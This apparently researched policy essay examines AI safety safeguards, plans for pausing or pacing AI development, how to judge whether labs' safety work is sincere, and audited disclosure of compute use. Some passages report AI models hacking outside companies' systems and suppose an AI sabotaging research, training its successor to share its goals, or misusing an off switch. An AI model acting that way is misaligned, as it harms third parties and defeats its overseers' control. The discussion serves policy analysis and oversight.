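Building the protections also taught Anthropic things it could use whether or not the danger was real. To limit outgoing data, its staff had to learn how data moved through the company's systems, which helped them detect and respond to other intrusions. When testers find a new way around the classifiers, the company can generate similar attacks and train the next version on them. Such lessons justify a safeguard only if they carry over to later systems and a cheap prototype wouldn't have taught the same things. Anthropic has doubts about the next steps, and quotes a RAND report that describes security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

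A working safeguard is also ready for others to adopt. Anthropic published its methods so that others could use them, and reports that some other companies have since built similar classifiers, though it doesn't show that they did so because of its example. A safeguard can be worth building because of its benefit to others. Suppose it costs 1 to build but saves its builder only 0.6. If a second lab with the same risk can copy it for 0.1, that lab gains 0.5, and the two labs together save more than they spend. The builder still loses 0.4, which is a reason for governments or other labs to share the cost. The argument fails if the design works only with the builder's systems, or if rivals see no need for it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger level would also help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about the level weakened its case.

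### The means to halt development

MIRI proposes something much larger. It wants governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Barnett and Scher ask for this because they see too little support for a halt now. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that building an off switch means having the ability to impose strict limits if there is the political will, not shutting down all AI development.

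According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the only acceptably safe course is for humanity to build the switch and then probably use it for a long halt. The argument from a 2 percent chance is therefore aimed at people who think MIRI is wrong about the danger. Barnett and Scher tell them that the same measures would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 technical measures that might contribute to a halt and grade how ready each one is. They see no technological hurdle for 15 of them, such as tracking shipments of AI chips and inspecting data centres. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining 8, including chips that can report their own location, had no working prototype. Most of the plans they examined rely on some of these 8. The grades cover only the technology,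 so even technically ready measures need laws, staff and agreements between governments.

Some of these safeguards take far longer to build than any likely warning would allow. Anthropic, which wants the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, compares a pause with the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The inspections and trust behind such agreements took decades to build, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A pause would also need agreed terms for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Governments can negotiate these terms at little cost long before they need them, so this work is a good candidate for early funding.

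Other parts of the switch become less useful with every year of delay. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, and chips are hard to find later if nobody tracks them when they are sold. Rival countries could fairly easily check that production of new chips had stopped, because only a few dozen factories make them. But stopping production would do little once the world had enough chips for dangerous AI.

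It is also unclear who would press the switch. Barnett and Scher ask whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow, which agency would be in charge and how many false alarms would be acceptable. They admit that someone could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends, and that hackers or a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other systems. They propose that several countries control it together. This would make abuse harder but prompt use less likely, because more governments would have to agree during an emergency. If joint control cut the chance of use from 90 percent to 50 percent, the safeguard in the first example would no longer be worth its cost.

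### Preparing to pace

Governments can also prepare to slow AI development without deciding whether to do it. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order American labs to slow down today with hardly any preparation, but that the result would be cruder and more costly. The simplest order would require the labs to use all their compute to serve customers. An international slowdown without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Technicians could instead modify data centres in advance so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones.

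The team disagrees about whether to slow AI development sharply now, but all of them want to try a moderate slowdown so that people learn how to do it. They would start, for example, by making labs use 5 percent of their compute for safety research and publish the results. Such a small share would do little harm even if the labs used all of it for capability research. Governments could raise the share once the rules worked, and could choose and vet outside auditors before there is anything to enforce.

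Some of the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter argued for preparing safeguards that might never be used. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI on the capacity for international coordination: "Maybe we never need to use it." Wolfe wanted people to start building it at once because many experts thought AI progress might accelerate dramatically within two years. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan.

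The American government can already use some powers at short notice. Fortune (2026) reports that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, after deciding that its capabilities resembled those of Anthropic models suspended under export controls. So governments may be more willing to act than the even chance in the example suggests. But officials used these powers to restrict access to finished models, not to slow research on the next ones.

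Some people think the time for preparation alone has passed. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly, state lawmakers called on the labs to immediately set up an agreed framework for pacing. If they are right, these measures are so likely to be needed that the comparison with insurance doesn't matter much, and the main question is how quickly anyone can make them work.

### When safeguards age or mislead

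A safeguard can go out of date before anyone needs it. Controls on AI chips work because training a leading model takes a great many chips. Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms may reduce that number, and that more countries may learn to make their own chips. Owners may not notice that they are paying for a safeguard that no longer protects them. An expiry date can prevent this by requiring them to show every year or two that the safeguard would still work against current systems, or to replace it. International agreements are slow to build, so it would be safer for a missed deadline to trigger a review than to end the agreement. Otherwise, a political dispute could remove the protection just before it was needed.

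An untested safeguard may also fail for reasons nobody thought of, like the burned cables on the Soyuz. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes plans by the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on AI's effects on society, to study how to run a "fire drill" for a sudden acceleration in AI. Lab leaders, boards and governments would have to make decisions in an imagined crisis. The institute also sees the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model for channels that may be necessary in an AI crisis. A drill on paper can show that two officials each think the other is in charge. But to find a fault like the burned cables, a lab would have to stop a real training run without warning its engineers and check that everything had stopped.

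Drills are most valuable once a safeguard exists. If they raise the chance that its owners will use it from 50 to 90 percent, the safeguard in the first example saves 1.08 instead of 0.6. Owners who have already paid for it should be willing to spend up to the extra 0.48 on drills. Someone who hasn't bought it yet should count both costs, so the safeguard and drills together are worthwhile only if the drills cost less than 0.08.

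False comfort is harder to fix. Soares objected to the employees' letter partly because phrases such as "develop security measures" leave readers feeling that ordinary methods can handle the problem. People who feel protected may take more risks. This effect, called risk compensation, also appears in models of AI races. In the first example, the safeguard stops being worth its cost if the extra risk-taking raises the chance of needing it from 2 to 2.5 percent, and above 5 percent people would be better off without it. Owners can reduce the danger by saying plainly what a safeguard doesn't cover. Anthropic did some of this in 2025, when it wrote that its classifiers weren't meant to block every trick or to hide single facts anyone could look up.

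The money could instead pay for work that people would certainly use, but certainty alone doesn't make that work better. A research project that is sure to save 1.1 is worth less than a safeguard that saves 1.2 on average, though one that is sure to save 1.5 is worth more. However, the value of a safeguard against a rare event is easy to exaggerate. Decades may pass before anyone can tell a 2 percent chance from a 1 percent chance, and at 1 percent the safeguard isn't worth its cost. Funders therefore have good reason to ask for a wide margin before they pay for something that may never be used.

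They can also favour safeguards that have everyday uses as well. Tracking chips helps to enforce export controls, and protecting a model's weights keeps out ordinary thieves. If everyday use covers half of a safeguard's cost, its expected value in a crisis has to cover only the other half. The safeguard is then worth buying even if there is only a 50% chance that its owners would use it in a crisis.

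## Judging whether safety work is done for prestige or position

A safeguard, a safety team, a published policy or a warning about human extinction can benefit a company by making it look responsible, even if it never prevents any harm. Critics of the frontier labs think the labs do much of their safety work for this reason, to gain prestige or a better position against rivals. If the critics are right, a lab's announcements about its safety spending are poor evidence of how much protection that spending provides.

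### What the critics allege

The simplest accusation is that talk of safety is marketing. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. CAIS is a nonprofit whose researchers also led the benchmark study of safetywashing. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories and that the share sale raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

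The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants the world to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Their agreement shows that people distrust Anthropic for very different reasons, but nobody has measured how much of the share price came from a reputation for safety.

A reputation for safety also helps a lab hire. Many of the best AI researchers worry about AI, and some will accept less money to work somewhere that seems careful. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz discusses Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI. He concludes that the promise to be "the good guys" was probably OpenAI's main selling point when it was starting, and early programmers took significant pay cuts to join. In late 2022 Sam Altman told a graduate student at Berkeley that he was thinking of committing a billion dollars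 to alignment, perhaps as a prize. The student took leave from his studies to join OpenAI, and Altman later stopped talking about the prize.

Other critics think the labs want rules that hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and Sacks said that this was hurting startups. A company can benefit from a rule even if complying costs it money. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a lab that earns $40 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million, so the large lab may gain more than it spends if the small one gives up. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, mostly avoids this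 problem because its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

In 2026 the argument moved from startups to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) notes that these models can be cheaper to run and that the frontier labs have to stop customers from switching to them. In July Nvidia organised an open letter in defence of open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic didn't sign, and Masnick accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. In September, China's state-run Global Times, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), called the slowdown proposals a way to maintain market dominance. In November, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) similarly pointed out that big American labs were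 warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial edge.

The timing is weak evidence about why the warnings began, because Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed or had customers to lose to a Chinese model. It is better evidence about which rules a lab chooses to support now. Even then, a rule can serve both a lab's profits and public safety. For example, once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't add a monitor or withdraw the model if somebody finds a dangerous use for it. That is a real reason to treat open-weight models differently, though doing so also benefits companies that sell access to closed ones.

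### Joining the race in the name of safety

The most serious accusation is that concern about safety gave people a reason to build the thing they feared. Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, he wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but delay its release, to give the company time to work on it before others caught up.

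In January 2020 he and several colleagues also published scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as its size, training data and compute increase. Critics in the AI safety community say every competitor learned from this what to do next. Many of the same researchers then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which became another strong rival to it.

Amodei's colleagues at the time expected somebody else to build such models soon anyway. Hao's reporting makes that less convincing, because researchers at Google and Meta asked for similar resources after GPT-3 appeared and their leaders refused until ChatGPT had succeeded. Still, people at both companies could see the opportunity, so the work probably brought forward, perhaps by a few years, large language models that would otherwise have been built later. The same uncertainty affects the earlier dispute about training on human feedback,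 because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without these researchers.

This accusation doesn't depend on anyone having been insincere. Amodei may have believed his whole argument and still have shortened the time available for safety research, so a test of motives can't show whether he shortened it.

### The race to the top

Amodei doesn't deny that Anthropic benefits from its reputation, and his "race to the top" plan uses that reputation. He wants the company to show that a responsible practice is possible, so that competition for staff, customers and good press pushes other companies to adopt it.

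Anthropic has hired thousands of people, and many chose it because of a particular practice. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei writes that when one of them accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to coordinate it. Anthropic also publishes technical methods that others can adopt and risk analyses that help the public judge all the labs.

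He denies that the plan amounts to building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that it works best when Anthropic is at the front of the field, and that being there speeds up everyone else too. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes.

There is some evidence that rivals copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards as its models reached certain levels of capability. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish such documents. The British government was also pressing labs to publish their safety policies that autumn, so competition for recruits may not be the only reason OpenAI and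 Google DeepMind followed.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but points out that a candidate may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which gives rivals a false idea of what matters to researchers. He also objects that, although Anthropic's example may start a race towards better practices, its models draw rivals into a race towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, and especially because Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still influence the others.

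Recruits can also reward labs only for what they can see. A candidate choosing between two offers can read each lab's safety policy, but she usually can't find out how much compute each safety team gets. The race to the top should therefore work better for published policies than for the division of resources behind them. If rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its practices, they can also copy its decisions to retreat from them.

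One advantage of the plan, which its critics tend to miss, is that the followers don't have to be sincere. A good filter against biological weapons blocks the same requests whether a company installed it out of worry or purely to impress recruits. Sincerity matters mainly for things that outsiders can't check and for promises that will be hard to keep later.

### When the motive matters

A finding can be sound whatever its sponsor hoped to gain. Anthropic may have published its work on induction heads partly to attract talent, but other researchers could look for the same patterns in other models, and a group at Stanford designed a new component around the idea. Likewise, a lab might emphasize the dangers of AI for profit and still be right about them.

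A lab's motive matters more for what it leaves out than for what it publishes. Suppose a lab runs 20 tests for dangerous behaviour and publishes only the 15 that went well. Each published result could be accurate and replicable, but the overall impression would be badly wrong. Outsiders can't correct for this unless they know about the other five tests. Motive also matters when only the lab has the data. METR could judge how fast Anthropic was speeding up because the company let it see internal records, but readers of METR's public report have to trust both organisations about the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

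A conflict of interest is a reason to ask for any missing results and for access to the data, but not to reject a result that anyone can repeat.

### What a costly act can reveal

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who can't tell in advance which applicants will be productive. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

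Getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. If the requirement is above 1, meeting it costs the less productive workers more than they would gain, so they don't. If it is below 2, the more productive workers still find it worthwhile. Between 1 and 2, employers can therefore tell the two groups apart, even if the course teaches nothing useful. Below 1, everyone gets the diploma, so employers can't use it to distinguish them.

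The same reasoning applies to a lab that says it cares about safety. Let G be what a company gains from looking sincere, C what an act costs it, and V the value that a sincere company places on the safety itself. A company that cares only about money will act when C is less than G, and a sincere one when C is less than G + V. The act therefore distinguishes them only if

G < C < G + V

Suppose safety work brings any company a gain in prestige or position (G) of 10, and a sincere company also values the safety itself (V) at 15. Both kinds of company will publish a policy that costs 5, but only the sincere one will make a sacrifice that costs 20. Neither will make one that costs 30, so refusing a sacrifice that large doesn't prove that a company's concern is fake.

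Real companies vary, so most acts are only partial evidence of sincerity. Suppose an observer thinks a lab has a 50 percent chance of being sincere. If 80 percent of sincere labs would take a certain step and 40 percent of insincere ones would too, seeing the lab take it should raise her estimate to 67 percent. If both kinds were equally likely to take the step, her estimate should not change.

G has to include everything the company gets, such as easier hiring, fewer lawsuits, friendlier regulators and any improvement to its products. C has to be what the company expected to lose when it acted. For example, Anthropic lost a great deal by holding back the first Claude in 2022, but nobody knew then how valuable a public chatbot would be, so the decision is weaker evidence than the size of the loss suggests.

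### Questions to ask a lab

A lab gives up almost nothing by promising a share of its compute to safety research, but keeping the promise means taking chips from other teams every month. An observer should therefore ask how much compute the safety team received, over what period and as a share of what total. If the lab publishes only the promise, she has very little evidence for judging its motives.

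She should also ask how much revenue the company gave up. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, which they will have to earn back. Compared with that spending, a donation of a few million dollars to safety research is a small price for good publicity. Delaying a major product is better evidence that a company cares about safety, provided the product was ready and customers wanted it.

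Bad news from a lab is useful evidence of its motives if it concerns the lab's own failures. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic may work as an advertisement, since it implies that the lab's product is very powerful. Admitting that its own model broke into another company's systems is more damaging to the lab. But such an admission is weaker evidence if the news would have come out anyway. When OpenAI disclosed what its models had done to Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and could have reported it.

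Anthropic's record on disclosing bad news is also mixed. It published the unflattering figure of about 6 percent of research compute for safety when no rival had published a comparable figure. But Mowshowitz reproduces Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic said that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim it later walked back. Amodei agrees that the company could have handled this better.

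Finally, giving outsiders access is riskiest for a company that has something to hide. Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators that Amodei promised. How much this reveals depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, and on who they are. Mills reports that some people distrust the independent safety groups because they have close ties to the industry and many share funders with it. Evaluators who hope to work for a lab also have a motive to judge it leniently.

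### Anthropic's list of sacrifices

In October 2026 Amodei answered Calvin's criticism with a list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that were good for safety and commercially costly. Mowshowitz sums up the argument as a claim that Anthropic has sent plenty of "costly signals". The right-hand column below gives a possible selfish reason for some of these actions. Amodei acknowledges that people can suggest such a reason for every decision.

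| What Anthropic did | What it gave up | What a purely commercial company might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supported California's law on frontier AI | Political goodwill, at a time when regulation was unpopular | Influence over the rules it would have to follow |
| Put strict biological safeguards on its models | Compute and some legitimate business | Less risk of a scandal or lawsuit |
| Delayed Claude Mythos | About two months of wider sales | Publicity for a powerful model |
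| Refused the US military's terms | Government business | Loyalty from staff and customers who dislike military uses |
| Declined to sell to companies based in China | Their business | Fewer chances for Chinese rivals to copy its models |
| Gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the later share price, if this means 5 percent of the company | Goodwill before selling shares to the public |

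The dispute with the military is probably the strongest evidence in the table. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and a company interested only in money would have had good reason to give in before that. The gift of stock was also very large. But neither act required Anthropic to build AI more slowly, nor did anything else in the table. Even the Mythos delay only restricted who could use a finished model. These sacrifices can show that Anthropic will lose money for its principles, but not that it will give up any of its lead. It went further on November 30, when it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

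Calvin's list of ways Anthropic was racing has a similar weakness as evidence of bad faith. A company that cared only about profit would spend heavily on compute and faster research, but so would one that sincerely believed it had to lead to influence everyone else. The two should behave differently once they are in front, when the sincere one would be willing to give up some of its lead.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

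In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-documented promise about safety compute. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

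The wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion over how to keep its promise. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. The announcement included no schedule. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and described the new team as its "chief basic research bet" among many teams that would contribute, so it could have counted some work outside the team toward the promise.

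OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise, and it benefited immediately. It ended the announcement by appealing to machine-learning experts to apply for jobs, and Leike later told *The New Yorker* that creating the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". By Spence's reasoning, a researcher deciding whether to join should have treated the promise alone as almost no evidence of OpenAI's sincerity.

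*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to 20 percent. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that its regular budget was far smaller, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. One of them said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant a fifth of the compute each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year.

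In passages Mowshowitz quotes from a later *New Yorker* article, four people who worked on or closely with the team estimate that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher says most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

These percentages may refer to different totals. Gan's model of a single lab assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that pace, OpenAI would have had a little over three times as much compute in May 2024 as in July 2023, when it made the pledge. One to two percent of the May 2024 total would be about 3 to 7 percent of the July 2023 total. That is far less than 20 percent, but a lawyer who read the pledge as 5 percent a year could argue that OpenAI had roughly kept it.

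OpenAI's executives don't seem to have thought the company was keeping its promise. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions about the compute. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to control future ones. That view of research is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the team had trouble getting chips while the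 promise was still in force.

The people who made the promise may have meant it, even if they didn't control the company's chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence as Altman returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a sincere group inside OpenAI may have won the pledge and later lost the power to enforce it.

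The public also took ten months to find out. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change it.

Smaller signs have appeared since then. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. Tech Brew repeats an exchange from *The New Yorker* in which reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety and an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Both are much less informative than the refused requests for chips, because a mission statement is easy to write or change and the representative may not have recognised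 the term.

### A commitment Anthropic kept

Anthropic kept a promise from its first scaling policy when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its accounts of what such protections cost are hard to reconcile. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had put them in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Eight months later, Amodei listed strong biological safeguards among the things that had been very costly commercially. Both could be true if the company made its filters much stricter in between, but the lower cost in the first account makes the original decision weaker evidence of sincerity. A purely commercial company might also build such filters, if only to avoid being the company whose model helped a terrorist.

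The timing is more impressive than the cost, because a company that wanted an excuse to delay could have waited for clear evidence that the model needed the protections.

### A commitment Anthropic weakened

The same policy contained a much more demanding promise. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a more flexible policy. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it didn't make sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

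Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests couldn't clearly show when a model crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible without government help. The company says it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

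These are reasonable grounds for changing a policy. If rivals would have overtaken Anthropic during a pause, even a sincere company might have been unwilling to pause. But rivals were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. For more than two years the company could use its commitment to stop to recruit people and impress lawmakers, and it withdrew the commitment before it ever had to stop. OpenAI's pledge likewise brought credit at the start and required a sacrifice only later. An observer should give little weight to either promise until the company has given something up for it.

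Anthropic was more open than OpenAI when it changed course. It announced its weaker pledges in a long public post that listed what had gone wrong with the old policy, although the signatories of the protest in November say it weakened them "quietly". Outsiders learned about OpenAI's broken pledge from anonymous employees. Announcing weaker pledges invites criticism, and Anthropic received plenty, so its openness counts in its favour. But it counts for less than it would have a few years earlier, because states had begun to require labs to publish their safety frameworks, which gives any company, sincere or not, a reason to remove promises it may break.

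The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, though Anthropic's models didn't yet require that review when it introduced the policy. The company has also replaced some of its hard commitments with public goals, and it grades its own progress. It had revised the policy four more times by July 8.

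Anthropic met at least one of these goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it aimed to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. It was only moderately confident of succeeding. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September against its biological filters, and declared the goal complete on October 6. A goal with a date and a comparison is much easier to check than a pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date". But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, and the work also improved a product it sells.

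## Making a promised split binding and checkable

When OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one team, it didn't say who would check that the team got it, or what would happen if it didn't. Such a promise binds a company only if outsiders can see whether the company is keeping it, and if breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it. In the second half of 2026, researchers, lawmakers and the labs themselves proposed several rules meant to meet those conditions. Most of them limit capability research and let the company decide what to do with the chips this frees up.

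### Five instruments

| Instrument | What outsiders must observe | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Whatever the company chooses to reveal | The teams that lose chips, if the company keeps its word | Managers drop it once it becomes expensive |
| Minimum share for safety | Total compute, and which work counts as safety | Customers or capability teams, as the company chooses | The company relabels other work, or takes the chips from customers and develops AI as fast as before |
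| Cap on capability research | Total compute, and which work counts as capability | Capability teams | Work moves into exempt categories, or better methods get more from the same chips |
| Delay before new models may do AI research | When training ended, and which model each internal job uses | Capability teams, who have to work with older AI | Older or exempt models turn out to be good enough |
| Ceiling on risk | Evidence about the danger, and an assessor's judgement of it | Whichever developer has the riskiest plans | Assessors make mistakes or give in to pressure |

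In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could still use new models immediately. The delay would make something like Anthropic's 14-day wait a rule for every large developer. It would slow the feedback from each model to the next, and postpone when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. If the rule exempted safety work, safety researchers would have a better assistant than capability researchers for those nine months, even with the same division of chips.

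Lifland argues that enforcing a delay takes nearly the same inspection as enforcing a cap, even though nobody has to add up chip-hours. An auditor has to confirm that no internal job uses the restricted model, which means knowing what all the company's chips are doing. The auditor would need the same knowledge to check a rule that requires approval before large training runs, or one that requires monitors on every AI agent. Otherwise, the company could obey any of these rules on the chips the auditor sees and ignore it on the rest.

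The ceiling on risk comes closest to what regulators want. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month, with independent assessors judging each company. A developer could move quickly if it had strong evidence of safety, and would otherwise have to slow down. But a company that stayed at the limit for a year would run an 11 percent risk, and three companies doing so independently would create a total risk of 30 percent. Assessors would also need to distinguish a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 3 percent, when informed people disagree about the danger by far more than that. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk ceiling the best regime in principle, but warn that its subjectivity makes it vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

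### A duty to publish instead of a ruling

The simplest of the August proposals that still allows research would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Outside auditors with extensive internal access would check these shares.

For the second floor, Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check that the company had published all the code and results from the work done on that 25 percent, with limited exceptions. The auditors wouldn't judge the work's purpose, so nobody would have to decide which research counts as safety, a question that has no agreed answer.

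Suppose a lab has to publish whatever it discovers with its safety compute. If it uses that compute to find a training method that would put it three months ahead of its rivals, the rivals can copy the method. The lab therefore has little reason to spend its safety compute on capability research, and good reason to spend it on work it doesn't mind sharing. If it does capability research with that compute anyway, anyone who reads its publications can see that. Other labs can also use the safety research it publishes.

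The deterrent is weaker for a lab that is behind, because if it spends safety compute on rediscovering what the leaders already know, it gives away nothing by publishing the result. Publication also spreads any capability gains, including to countries where the floors don't apply, and the history of induction heads and H3 suggests that there would be some. Some legitimate safety findings, such as a new way to get weapon instructions out of a model, would be dangerous to release. Somebody has to decide on these exceptions, so the rule reduces the amount of judgement needed but doesn't eliminate it.

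### Logging, sorting, disclosure and audit

Both floors depend on a trustworthy account of where the compute goes. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean, who had worked on the August proposals, described how to produce one, which they call a verified compute allocation disclosure.

The company starts by logging every job its chips run. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, the log also names the person responsible, the code, the data, any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs the job started. For customer jobs, it gives the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the exchange. It includes a transcript only where the customer's terms let the company keep one.

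Then the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and other work, using a strict definition that counts most mixed projects as capability. The company also estimates how much compute sits idle, for example in spare machines or new racks that it hasn't switched on yet.

The shares are published every two weeks or so. Larsen and Dean want each report to explain the method, give the conversion rates between chips, estimate the error and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. They also want it to describe perhaps 30 projects that aren't capability research, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

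Those 30 projects are a cheap check on the sorting. If a tenth of the supposedly exempt compute really went to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 comes from that tenth is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

If the true figure is 2 percent, the chance falls to 45 percent. The sample would therefore expose large abuses but often miss small ones. That is acceptable for a rule meant to slow research overall, though readers still have to recognise capability research from the company's own description.

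Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. The auditor might accept a wrong label for logged work or miss compute that was never logged. Larsen and Dean think the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap has much more reason to cheat than one that only has to report. They believe auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, its capability research would be about 18 percent faster than its report implied.

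Where a company publishes its figures also matters. Larsen and Dean would first put them in the safety framework that California already requires large developers to publish, then move them into financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. Executives could still lie, and employees could mislead them. But a chief executive and board who are liable for a number have a strong incentive to check it, and they can investigate the company more thoroughly than any outsider.

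### From 64 to 19 percent

The other half of the November proposal is to move compute out of capability research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with a made-up company before and after the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer exchanges that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
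| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The training exchanges count towards capability, so the total subject to the cap falls from 66 to 20 percent. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to the monitors and 7 to non-capability research. Larsen and Dean's cap would not require any of the freed share to go to research, so a company could comply by giving all 46 points to customers. A lab like Anthropic, where demand exceeds supply, would have a strong commercial incentive to do so. Anyone who wants more safety research, as well as more time for it, therefore needs a minimum share for safety research alongside the cap.

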